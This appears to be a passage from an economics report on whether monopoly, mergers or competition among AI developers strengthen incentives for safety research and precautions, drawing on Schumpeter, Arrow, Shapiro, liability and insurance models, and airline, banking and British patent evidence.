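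That coincidence depends on the numbers, and on the same precautions protecting customers and strangers alike.

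## Who gains more from a safety advance, an incumbent or a challenger?

The models above assume that firms already know how to make a product safer and only have to decide how much to spend. But much AI safety work is a search for techniques that no one has discovered yet. A developer's incentive to fund that search depends on how much more it would earn with the new technique than without it. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether firms with market power gain more from inventions than firms without it.

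### Schumpeter's case for large firms

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter credited large firms with much of economic progress. He argued that a large firm has better access to money and can put abler people in charge of more of the industry. He also argued that the prospect of high profits draws firms into risky ventures, and that a secure position lets a firm plan far ahead. One of his examples is the Aluminum Company of America. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell by about 88%, while output rose from 30 tonnes to 103,400. He noted that critics of this "monopoly" have to assume that many small firms would have cut costs about as well.

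Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, a chapter from a later edition of the same book, argues that long-term investment is risky in a changing industry. Patents, secrecy and even restrictions on output can protect such an investment, and he thought they could speed up progress, much as brakes let people drive faster. He thought even a monopolist was under pressure from the threat of new products, which "disciplines before it attacks". But he granted that an ordinary cartel just raises prices, without changing its members' methods.

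Applied to AI safety, Schumpeter's argument could mean that rent pays for safety research, or that the hope of rent motivates it. A developer doesn't need rent to pay for research that will earn back its cost, since outside investors can fund it. For this reason, Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers the financing argument much weaker now than in Schumpeter's day. Rent matters more for safety work that loses money. A firm that only breaks even has nothing to spend on such work, while the monopolist in this report's first example could spend all $1.8 billion of its rent on protecting strangers and stay in business, though it might not choose to.

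Extra profit motivates a firm to work on safety only if the firm needs a safety advance to earn it. If a developer would earn $10 billion with the advance and $2 billion without it, it gains $8 billion from the advance. If a merger lets the developer earn $10 billion either way, it gains nothing from the advance. The incentive created by future rents is therefore a poor argument for giving a firm rents now that it would keep without making the advance.

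### Arrow's reply

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose buyers take Q million units a year at a price of 100 − Q dollars, and the invention cuts unit cost from $60 to $50. Before the invention, the monopolist sells 20 million units a year at $80 and makes a profit of $400 million. Afterwards it sells 25 million at $75 and makes $625 million, so the invention is worth $225 million a year to the monopolist.

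In the competitive industry, firms sell 40 million units at $60. An inventor with a patent can charge them a royalty of $10 a unit and earn $400 million. At a higher royalty, the firms would go back to the old method. If everyone could use the invention free, the price would fall to $50, buyers would buy another 10 million units, and society would gain $450 million. Both inventors gain less than society could, but the gap is much larger for the monopolist.

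The monopolist gains less because its new profit of $625 million replaces $400 million it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow's argument also applies to safety that customers value, as long as they can judge the risk. If the $60 consists of $40 in production costs and $20 in expected harm to the buyer, and a safety technique halves the harm, every figure above stays the same.

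If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the inventor's most profitable price is $55, so the old method no longer limits what it can charge. Economists call such an invention drastic. It is worth $2,025 million to the inventor in the competitive industry and $1,625 million to the monopolist. The $400 million difference equals the monopolist's original profit. The inventor gains only 25% more than the monopolist, compared with 78% more in the first case. The replacement effect therefore discourages small improvements proportionately more than breakthroughs.

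Arrow's monopolist is unusually secure because nobody else can enter the market or make the invention. He considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition if new firms could overturn it with their own innovations. He also ignored the difficulty of stopping others from copying an invention, but conceded that a monopolist might capture more of an invention's value when copying is hard to prevent.

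### When a rival might get there first

In Arrow's model, a monopolist that doesn't invent keeps its old profit. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a challenger would get the invention instead. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) reviews their answer and the replies to it.

In the example, a challenger with the patent on the $50 method could charge just under $60, take all 40 million sales and earn $400 million, leaving the incumbent with nothing. Getting the patent first is therefore worth $625 million to the incumbent: the $225 million it would gain plus the $400 million it would otherwise lose. The challenger would pay at most $400 million, so the incumbent outbids it, which economists call preemption. For a drastic invention, the two would bid the same, because the winner would earn the full monopoly profit and the loser would earn nothing.

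Salant (1982) pointed out in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the result depends on the firms being unable to trade the patent afterwards. If a patent is worth $400 million to the challenger and $625 million to the incumbent, a challenger that wins it can sell it to the incumbent for a price in between, say $500 million. If both firms expect that sale, winning is worth $500 million to each, because the challenger would receive that price and the incumbent would avoid paying it. Neither will outbid the other, and the firm that can do the research more cheaply gets the patent.

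Jennifer Reinganum objected that spending more on research doesn't guarantee winning. While both firms are still searching, the incumbent keeps earning its old profit, so it has less reason to hurry. She found that an incumbent invests less than a challenger when the invention is drastic. Gilbert adds that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent can invest more than twice as much as the challenger.

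Baker (2007) argues in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* that preemption is unlikely to matter if the incumbent already faces competition or can't block its rivals' other routes to an innovation. Both conditions seem to hold at the AI frontier in late 2026. Preemption would be more likely to matter for a sole remaining developer that was a few months ahead of its followers and could keep its techniques from them.

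### Three things that decide the gain

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible. Arrow showed that a firm with little to lose gains more from innovation, and Schumpeter that the prospect of a large, profitable business encourages it. Both concern the difference between what a firm earns if it innovates and what it earns if it doesn't. Shapiro splits this difference into three parts. If M is the profit margin per unit and X is the number of units sold, the gain from innovating is

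X₀ΔM + M₀ΔX + ΔMΔX,

where X₀ and M₀ are sales and margin without the innovation, and ΔX and ΔM are the increases it brings. The figures below, in millions of dollars, apply this to the $10 cost cut.

| | Higher margin on old sales | Old margin on extra sales | Extra margin on extra sales | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure monopolist | 100 | 100 | 25 | 225 |
| One of ten competitive firms | 40 | 0 | 360 | 400 |
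| Monopolist whose rival would otherwise innovate | 0 | 0 | 625 | 625 |

The monopolist in the last row starts from zero because, without the innovation, it would lose its whole market.

Shapiro's first principle, contestability, is that firms innovate more when offering customers better value wins or protects profitable sales. If customers are too attached to their current supplier to switch, only the first part of the formula applies, so the firm with the most customers gains most. The second, appropriability, is that a firm innovates more if it captures more of the value it creates. Rapid copying reduces its share. The third, synergies, is that firms innovate better when they combine complementary assets. For example, one AI developer might have better safety tests and another more computing power to run them.

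To assess a merger, Shapiro asks how much of the profit from one firm's innovation would come at the other firm's expense. Suppose a safer agent would add $100 million to developer A's profit, $60 million of it taken from developer B. If A owned B, the agent would add only $40 million to their combined profit. Shapiro would therefore presume that a merger between two firms with very few other research rivals slows innovation, unless the companies can show large enough gains from synergies or from keeping more of the value their innovations create.

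Shapiro illustrates the presumption with the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies working on enzyme therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The US Federal Trade Commission chose not to challenge the merger, and its chairman argued that economists had established no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro accepts that as a general statement but thinks his own principles might well have led to a challenge.

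A merger can also reduce the variety of research. Shapiro notes that Intel found it very hard to pursue two microprocessor designs at once, and Arrow stressed the value of trying many approaches early on, when nobody knows which will work. AI safety research seems to be at that stage. A merged developer that kept only one of its predecessors' approaches would save money, but it might drop the one that would have worked.

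### New products can reverse the ranking

Arrow's proof covers cheaper ways to make the same product. A new product may sell alongside the old one, and a monopolist that owns both can set their prices together. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) shows that even a secure monopolist may then gain more from the new product than a challenger would.

Suppose the best version of a product costs $4 to supply and buyers value it at between $10 and $15, spread evenly. A monopolist charges $10 and sells to everyone. A new basic version would cost $1.50 to supply, and the same buyers would value it at between $8 and $12. The monopolist would sell it for $8 to three-quarters of them and raise the price of the best version to $10.75, gaining 56 cents per buyer. A challenger would earn 25 cents per buyer by launching the basic version against the monopolist,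 or 6 cents by launching it against competitive sellers of the best version. If development cost 40 cents per buyer, only the monopolist would develop the basic version. No buyer would benefit, though, because the monopolist would use it to charge the buyers who value the product most a higher price for the best version.

When all buyers prefer the new product at the same price, a monopolist gains exactly as much from adding it as a challenger facing competitive sellers of the old product, and less than a challenger facing a monopolist. This would apply to a technique that makes a model more reliable without making it less useful. But some safeguards also make a model refuse more requests, which may suit a school and annoy a security researcher. Earlier work by Yongmin Chen and Schwartz found that when buyers disagree about which product is better, a monopolist may gain more than a challenger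 from adding the new one. A sole developer could thus have more reason than a newcomer to add an especially cautious model to its range.

### The cost of a pause

Adopting a new technology can interrupt production, and *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008) argued that this gives a monopolist another reason to innovate less. A firm loses its margin on each sale it misses during the interruption, and a monopolist's margin is larger. In Arrow's example, a three-month stoppage would cost the monopolist $100 million of its old profit, while competitive firms, which sell at cost, would lose none.

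An AI developer that withdraws a model to fix a safety fault faces the same kind of loss. Suppose a monopolist earns a margin of $15 a month on each customer and a developer with rivals earns $5. Withdrawing the model for a month costs them $15 and $5 per customer. Most of the monopolist's customers will probably come back because they have no rival to go to, but the other developer may lose some of its customers for good. If each of those would have stayed another two years, losing one costs a further $120. The pause then costs the developer with rivals more per customer than it costs the monopolist if more than one customer in twelve leaves.

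Delaying a new model is different from withdrawing an old one, because the old model stays on sale. The developer loses only the extra profit that the new model would have brought. If Arrow's invention is a new model awaiting release, three more months of testing cost the monopolist a quarter of $225 million, or $56 million. They cost the competitive inventor $100 million, or far more if somebody else launches first. The replacement effect that weakens a monopolist's interest in new products also makes it cheaper for the monopolist to wait. (Schumpeter thought some waiting was sensible anyway, since a firm that adopts every link in a chain of improvements pays to switch each time.)

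Switchover costs are therefore a reason to expect a monopolist to resist interrupting a profitable service, such as by shutting down a model after a warning sign, but a weaker reason to expect it to rush a release. This difference could matter a good deal for catastrophe risk, depending on whether the danger comes from models already in use or from the next one.

### Which safety advances does this cover?

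Some safety advances make it possible to sell a new product. Suppose clients won't buy an autonomous agent until a developer can make it stay within its permissions, and the agent would then earn $5 billion, $3 billion of it at the expense of an incumbent's existing assistant. The advance is worth $5 billion to a newcomer but only $2 billion to the incumbent, and the $3 billion difference is the replacement effect. The effect disappears if the newcomer would otherwise launch the agent and the incumbent can prevent that by developing the advance first. The incumbent would then lose the $3 billion from its assistant either way, so the advance is worth $5 billion to it as well.

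Other advances protect a product that a developer already sells. If a technique removes a 10% chance of an accident that would end sales, it is worth $2 billion to a firm with $20 billion of future profit at stake, and $100 million to a firm with $1 billion. Because the technique doesn't replace the product, existing profits add to the incentive to invest. Much of the monitoring and securing of deployed models probably protects existing products in this way, and Arrow's argument is not a reason to expect a monopolist to neglect it.

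A developer that publishes its safety research can't capture all the benefits, a problem economists call appropriability. Suppose a discovery costs $1 billion to make, becomes obsolete after a year, and would save each of four equal developers $400 million in that time. If the others can copy it for free, none of the four will pay for it, since each would save less than it spent. A single developer serving all their customers would save $1.6 billion, so it would fund the work. Even if it raised prices and lost a quarter of those customers, it would save about $1.2 billion.

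A developer could keep the discovery secret, but then its rivals' customers would go without the protection. Selling it is also difficult because, as Arrow pointed out, a buyer can't judge the value of information until he has it, and then he no longer needs to pay. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Arrow expected the greatest under-investment in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Much of the work on how AI models reason, or why training sometimes gives them unwanted goals, is of this kind. He proposed funding from governments and other bodies that don't depend on profit, and also mentioned research institutes financed by industries. Four developers that each paid $250 million into such an institute could make the discovery without merging.

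An advance that only spares strangers from harm brings neither an incumbent nor a challenger any revenue, so these incentives are missing. But when developers face a shared hazard, each benefits if its rivals copy its safety research. Suppose three developers, each worth $1 trillion, each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy all three, and one of them finds a technique that halves the chance. If it alone uses the technique, the total risk falls from about 3% to 2.5%, which saves it $5 billion in expected value. If it publishes the technique and the others adopt it, the risk falls to 1.5%, which saves it $15 billion. The developer therefore gains by publishing a technique it already has, but its own share of the benefit may be too small to pay for the research.

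## Do monopoly profits make a firm more careful?

A firm with high profits may be more willing to pay for safety measures that don't increase sales, for three reasons. It can afford precautions that earn nothing. It has more to lose if a disaster puts it out of business. And if customers pay extra because they trust the firm, cutting corners puts that extra income at risk. These mechanisms protect different people and fail under different conditions, though they are easily confused.

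### Paying for precautions that earn nothing

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that business owners value ethical conduct and will give up more profit for it when they are richer. Competition can then spread misconduct even if no one becomes greedier. If one factory cuts its costs by hiring children, prices fall. Other owners earn less, so they are less willing to pay for adult labour, and some would go bankrupt if they tried. An importer whose rivals bribe customs officials to avoid tariffs faces the same pressure.

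The AI developer in the earlier example spends $3 billion a year on training and $2 a month on each customer. Suppose 50 cents of that $2 pays for safeguards that protect only strangers. In competition, the developer breaks even at a price of $5 on a billion customer-months a year. If a rival drops the safeguards and charges $4.50, the developer has to match that price, and it loses $500 million a year if it keeps its own safeguards. The monopolist in the same example could save $400 million a year by dropping them, but its rent of $1.8 billion lets its owners keep them if they want to.

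Shleifer concludes that moral pressure works better on firms with rents. Protesters can persuade Nike, which earns rents from its name, not to use child labour, while a subcontractor that earns no rents may not survive the change. By the same logic, employees and the public could more easily shame a rich AI developer into protecting third parties. Unlike the other arguments for rents, this one doesn't depend on customers noticing the danger or courts punishing it, but it does depend on owners who care and managers who spend the money accordingly.

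Shleifer does not recommend monopoly, because he thinks competition promotes ethical behaviour in the long run. In his view, competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for good conduct and enforce it better. This argument is reasonable for child labour but weaker for a catastrophe that could happen before those benefits appear.

### Having more to lose

A firm's franchise value is what its future profits are worth today, and the firm loses all of that value if it fails or a regulator closes it. Suppose a monopolist's franchise value is $400 billion, while three rivals sharing the same market would have $100 billion each. A precaution that cuts the chance of losing this value by one percentage point is worth $4 billion to the monopolist and $1 billion to each rival. If it costs $2 billion, only the monopolist buys it.

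But a firm can't lose more than it is worth. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the monopolist stands to lose 4% of that amount and each rival stands to lose 1%.

Suppose a developer that spends x billion dollars on safety has a 1/x percent chance of causing the disaster. If it has V billion dollars at stake, it minimises its spending plus its expected loss, x + V/(100x), by choosing x = √V/10.

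| | Amount at stake | Safety spending | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of three rivals | $100bn | $1bn | 1% |
| Monopolist | $400bn | $2bn | 0.5% |
| Someone who counts all the harm | $10,000bn | $10bn | 0.1% |

The chance that at least one of the three rivals causes a disaster is almost 3%, so in this example monopoly removes five-sixths of the risk while total safety spending falls from $3 billion to $2 billion. The monopolist still spends only a fifth of what it should. (The example ignores the danger that one rival's disaster destroys the others, and any race between them.)

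Franchise value, the value of the future profits a firm expects to earn, can also discourage gambling. Suppose a rushed release has a 90% chance of adding $30 billion to a firm's value and a 10% chance of ruining it. A rival worth $100 billion goes ahead because its expected gain of $27 billion exceeds its expected loss of $10 billion. The monopolist, worth $400 billion, has the same expected gain but an expected loss of $40 billion, so it waits.

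Firms can also fail because they run out of money, and safety spending can make that more likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which both accidents and poor profits can put a firm out of business. The firm may take more care than is efficient if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but it takes too little if poor profits are. For instance, a start-up that moves $1 billion from its next model into safety might cut its chance of ruin by accident by one percentage point but raise its chance of bankruptcy by three. A monopolist with steady profits hardly faces this trade-off.

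All of this assumes that a disaster would end the firm's profits. Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue a critical industry. A sole AI developer that hospitals and banks depended on would be especially hard to close. If it expected a rescue three times out of four, its expected loss from a disaster would fall from $400 billion to $100 billion, the same as a rival's.

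### What liability and insurance change

A firm can also do great harm to strangers and keep earning, so franchise value gives it no reason to prevent such harm. Liability gives it a reason by making it pay. If courts award full compensation, a $50 billion accident costs the monopolist and a rival worth $100 billion the same amount. A $200 billion accident costs the monopolist $200 billion but the rival only $100 billion, because the rival goes bankrupt. So with full compensation, the monopolist's extra wealth makes it more careful only about accidents too large for a smaller firm to pay for.

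Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might do. Trout asks which AI developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He found this extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, plausible for many start-ups, and uncertain for OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures date from 2025, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue is now close to $20 billion. For claims of that size, inability to pay is probably a poor reason to want the leading developers to merge. Against a $10 trillion claim, all of them would be judgment-proof, and so would any company that a merger could create.

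Limited wealth doesn't always reduce care. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that when a firm expects an accident to bankrupt it, some of the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to victims after an accident, which makes safety cheaper for the firm. This effect is weaker when accidents are rare, so it does little to prevent catastrophes.

Compulsory insurance can make a small firm take into account harm it couldn't pay for. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year but save an uninsured start-up only $25 million. If the law requires full cover and the insurer charges the expected loss, the precaution saves the start-up the full $100 million by cutting its annual premium from $200 million to $100 million. The start-up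 wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss without insurance is only $50 million a year.

The scheme works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can't, the premium stays at $200 million whatever the firm does, and the firm no longer pays for the accident either. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers can often overcome this problem by inspecting firms, setting safety rules and paying for research. He cites evidence from environmental accidents that judgment-proof firms take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. For AI, he favours a mandate that would encourage the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally jointly owned, to cover catastrophic risks. Such an insurer could give several independent developers some of the incentives of a single large one.

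Insurance could not cover every risk. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers for the risks that insurers can't bear, based on how dangerous each developer's work is. The charge would act as a tax on risk and could apply to a monopolist or to ten rivals.

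### Keeping a good name

Customers who can't judge safety before they buy can still refuse to come back. In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed that this threat works only if the firm earns enough on each sale to miss the customers it would lose. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, set out the condition. Suppose that a careful firm's cost per unit is H, a careless firm's is L, and the price is P. Buyers discover carelessness after a year and never return. Cheating saves H − L once, and it costs the firm P − H in every later year. At an annual interest rate r, the firm stays careful if

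(P − H)/r ≥ H − L.

If care raises the unit cost from $6 to $10 and the interest rate is 10%, the price has to be at least $10.40 to keep the firm from cheating. The premium of 40 cents a year is then worth $4, which is what the firm would save by cheating. At $10.20 the premium is worth only $2, so the firm cheats.

A firm doesn't need a monopoly to earn this premium. A newcomer offering the same product for $10.20 would find no buyers, because buyers would realise that the newcomer could profit by cheating at that price. The premium doesn't have to be rent either. If entering the market costs $4 per unit of yearly sales, a careful firm breaks even over its lifetime, but once it has entered, it still loses $4 by cheating. An AI developer that is only recovering past training costs can therefore have a reputation worth protecting. Training costs that it must pay again next year don't create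 this incentive, because a firm that lost its customers would stop paying them.

Reputation may also fail even when the price is high enough that it should work. Rasmusen and Perri describe a market in which buyers expect poor quality from every seller. No firm can then profit by being careful, because buyers wouldn't believe it. Buyers also need some idea of what care costs. If a careful product costs one firm $11.50 to make instead of $10, that firm will cheat at any price below $12.05, but buyers who don't know its costs may trust it at $10.40. More efficient firms can sometimes set themselves apart by spending conspicuously, because a firm that planned to cheat would not earn the money back.

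Rare accidents are a bigger problem. Suppose carelessness has only a 5% chance of coming to light each year, and a careless firm saves $4 a unit until it is caught. The premium needed to keep it careful rises from 40 cents to $8. If the chance is 1%, the premium is $40, four times the cost of making the product. Reputation is therefore much better at preventing an AI system's everyday mistakes than a disaster that might not happen while the present managers are in charge. It also does little to protect people who aren't customers, because they can't take their business elsewhere.

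A monopolist can easily charge the premium, but its customers may not be able to leave if it cheats. Market power therefore makes a good reputation more valuable but also harder to lose. At a price of $11, the premium is worth $10 per unit, well above the $4 that cheating saves. But if three-quarters of the customers stay after discovering the cheating, the monopolist loses only $2.50 per unit, which is less than it saves, so it cheats.

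*Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) models reputation in a market where several firms sell different versions of a product. It separates two changes that people often treat alike as "more competition". When the versions become closer substitutes, a firm gains less from keeping its reputation, so keeping it careful takes more legal liability. When the number of firms grows, each firm also gains less from its reputation, but its potential gain from cutting safety may rise or fall, so the liability needed may rise or fall too.

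The example suggests one reason for the difference. Closer substitutes push down the price, and a drop from $10.40 to $10.20 is enough to make cheating profitable. A firm that keeps its price but loses half its sales has half as much premium to lose, but it also saves half as much by skimping on each unit, so it is no more tempted to cheat. Much AI safety research, however, is a fixed cost. The saving from skimping on it doesn't shrink with sales, so the smaller firm is more tempted. How a merger between AI developers affects reputation therefore depends partly on how similar the remaining models are. Two developers with nearly interchangeable models might have less reason to protect their reputations than four with distinct ones.

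### Profits and accidents in airlines

Airlines are a good place to look for these effects because investigators record their accidents and the companies disclose their finances. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before. She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

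That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that the link arose because some airlines had better managers, who improved both profit and safety.

The effect of profits on safety seems to come from the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the six largest, although her accident data can't rule out the same effect for airlines of every size. The difference between large and small airlines was clear in a second set of data, which covered hazardous incidents at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. For each extra percentage point of profit margin, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents, while the largest reported more. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to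 raise money or may face closer inspection. Her results are a better reason to worry about a financially struggling AI developer than to expect extra care from a dominant one. They also can't show whether profits improve safety by paying for it, by giving an airline more to lose or by supporting its reputation.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern when he studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to the university, accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target. The chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which the airline's results differed from the target, in either direction. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents. Madsen thinks people take risks to reach a goal that is within sight, often without realising it. If he is right, monopoly profits offer limited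 protection, because investors can also set a rich company's targets just out of reach.

An airline can also earn more because it is efficient or because demand is strong, so profit is an imperfect measure of market power. The 1978 deregulation of American airlines, which exposed them to price competition, tests the effect of competition more directly. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that accidents per flight fell by 54% between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, in line with the earlier trend. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, which is evidence against widespread cuts in maintenance. But *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005), which uses a longer run of data, finds that accident rates per departure had been rising since 1978. Throughout the period,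 a federal regulator set minimum safety standards, and frontier AI may not have equally firm ones.

Rose's 1991 survey also covers how customers react to crashes. Under regulation, from 1960 to 1977, a fatal accident had virtually no effect on demand for the airline. After deregulation, airlines lost traffic equal to 10% to 15% of one month's total, mostly within two months, though this estimate rests on 13 accidents and is barely significant. When a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of passengers who booked in the next two weeks avoided DC-10s. Within eight weeks, bookings had recovered to at least 90% of normal. Share prices fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after a fatal accident with passengers on board. If a fatal crash costs an airline so little, reputation alone probably gives airlines only a weak incentive to prevent rare disasters.

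### Banks with something to lose

Banking is a closer test of franchise value, because deposit insurance shifts much of the cost of failure to the insurer. If the insurer charges every bank the same rate, a bank's owners keep the gains from risky loans, while the insurer repays depositors if the bank fails. The owners are restrained by the prospect of losing the bank's charter, its legal permission to operate, which is worth more when the bank has few competitors.

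Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, sought to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades and then ran into trouble in the early 1980s. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, so banks took on riskier assets and held less capital to absorb losses. A working-paper version, Keeley (1988), tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that falling charter values were associated with greater risk.

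*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviews the later evidence, which it calls "mixed", and argues that market power can make banks riskier through their borrowers. A bank with few competitors charges more interest, and a borrower who owes more has less to gain from a safe project.

Suppose a company borrows $100 from a bank and can choose between a project that certainly returns $120 and one that returns $121 with a 94% chance and nothing otherwise. If the project fails, the company goes bankrupt and repays nothing. At 3% interest, the safe project leaves the company $17 and the risky one $16.92 on average, so it chooses the safe project. At 18%, the safe project leaves $2 and the risky one $2.82 on average, so it chooses the risky one. The bank still prefers to charge 18%, because it can expect about $111 back instead of $103. In this example,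 the market power that lets the bank charge the higher rate increases both its expected profit and its chance of a loss.

Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, built a model in which competition makes banks less likely to fail, and found support for it in data on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. Even on this view, however, the overall effect of competition on bank failures can go either way. Competition lowers interest rates on loans, which makes each borrower safer but also reduces what the bank collects from borrowers who repay, and the bank needs that income to cover losses on those who don't.

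Something similar could happen in AI if a sole developer charged high prices to companies that build products on its model. The developer might test the model thoroughly because it has a large franchise value to protect, while its customers, left with thin margins, might skimp on testing their products.

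## Is there a middle level of competition at which safety research peaks?

Arrow argued that competition encourages innovation, and Schumpeter that it can discourage it. They could both be right at different levels of competition. Innovation would then rise to a peak as a market became more competitive and fall after that, tracing an upside-down U. If AI safety research followed the same curve, consolidation would help or harm it depending on which side of the peak the industry was on.

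*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents the best-known model in which innovation peaks at a middle level of competition, and evidence for it from British firms.

### Getting ahead and catching up

Each industry in the model has two firms that sell the same product, and each innovation cuts a firm's unit cost by the same proportion. Neither firm can get more than one step ahead, because whenever the leader innovates again, its rival learns to copy the previous step. So the two firms are always either level or one step apart.

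Suppose an innovation halves costs and customers spend $100 million a year. The leader can make for $5 a product that costs the laggard $10. It charges just under $10, takes every sale and earns $50 million, while the laggard earns nothing. Evenly matched firms also earn nothing if they compete freely, because they undercut each other until the price equals cost. If they collude perfectly, they split the $50 million evenly. The model measures competition by Δ, the share of a leader's profit that an evenly matched firm fails to earn. Δ runs from 0.5 under perfect collusion to 1 with no collusion.

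Competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to innovate, which is called the escape-competition effect. If a leader earns $50 million, taking the lead adds $25 million to the profit of a firm that already earns $25 million, but $50 million to that of a firm that earns nothing. Competition gives a laggard less reason to innovate. It earns nothing now, and catching up brings it $25 million under perfect collusion but no immediate profit under full competition. It still has some reason to innovate under full competition, because once it catches up it can go on to take the lead.

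Let n be the average number of innovations a firm's research produces in a year, at a cost of n²/2 times the industry's yearly revenue. Let π be a leader's profit as a share of that revenue, and h the rate at which laggards catch up by free copying. If firms value future profits as much as present ones, the effort of each evenly matched firm is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

and the effort of a laggard is

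n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀.

More competition raises n₀, and a higher n₀ lowers n₋₁. With π = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the equations give these results:

| | Low competition (Δ = 0.5) | Middle (Δ = 0.75) | High (Δ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort of each evenly matched firm | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Effort of a laggard | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average wait until one firm takes the lead | 1.07 years | 0.81 years | 0.67 years |
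| Average wait until the laggard catches up | 1.48 years | 1.68 years | 1.86 years |
| Both waits together | 2.55 years | 2.49 years | 2.53 years |
| Innovations per industry per year | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |
| Average research spending per year | $13.3m | $15.3m | $16.8m |

Each cycle in an industry has two innovations, as one firm takes the lead and the other then catches up. Moving from low to middle competition shortens the wait for the first innovation by more than it lengthens the wait for the second, so the cycle speeds up. Moving from middle to high competition lengthens the second wait by more than it shortens the first, so the cycle slows down. Firms are evenly matched 42% of the time at low competition but only 27% at high competition, so more industries are waiting for a discouraged laggard to catch up. This shift in the mix of industries causes innovation to peak at a middle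 level of competition.

In this example, innovation peaks at Δ = 0.725, only about 2% above its level at either end of the range. Research spending keeps rising as competition increases, by a quarter in total, because evenly matched firms pay more and more for each gain in speed. So even for ordinary research, innovation can peak at a middle level of competition while spending continues to rise.

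Whether innovation peaks at a middle level of competition also depends on h, how easily laggards can copy. With π = 0.5, there is such a peak only if h lies between about 0.14 and 0.47. Innovation always falls with competition when h is below that range and always rises when h is above it. If the best open-weight AI developers stay within about three months of the leaders largely by copying, frontier AI may be an industry where more competition always means more innovation.

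### The evidence from British firms

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They counted each firm's American patents, weighting them by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as 1 minus firms' average profit margin, where profit is operating profit less the cost of capital. A score of 1 means price equals cost, and 0.9 means firms keep a tenth of their sales as profit.

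Across 354 industry-year observations, patenting rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95 and then fell. That peak is close to the median industry's score, so many industries lay on each side of it. Research spending, another measure of innovation, also rose and then fell with competition, but this result was not statistically significant because the sample was smaller.

Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful innovator may drive out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy: the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European single market and the interventions of Britain's competition regulator. The curve hardly changed. The data also supported two further predictions of the model. More competitive industries had wider gaps between leaders and followers, and the hump was steeper in industries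 with closely matched firms.

The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the data after Aghion and Howitt, two of the paper's five authors, won the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. One of his concerns was that the paper had fitted a quadratic curve, which can't level off without eventually turning down. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (Gelman, 2025), he fitted a curve that could rise and then flatten, and it still turned down. But the hump was faint until he adjusted for lasting differences between industries. His main objection, which the new curve couldn't address, was that the paper measured innovation by weighted patent counts. A shorter version, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (Gelman, 2025), adds that the result depends on assuming a curve of the same shape for every industry.

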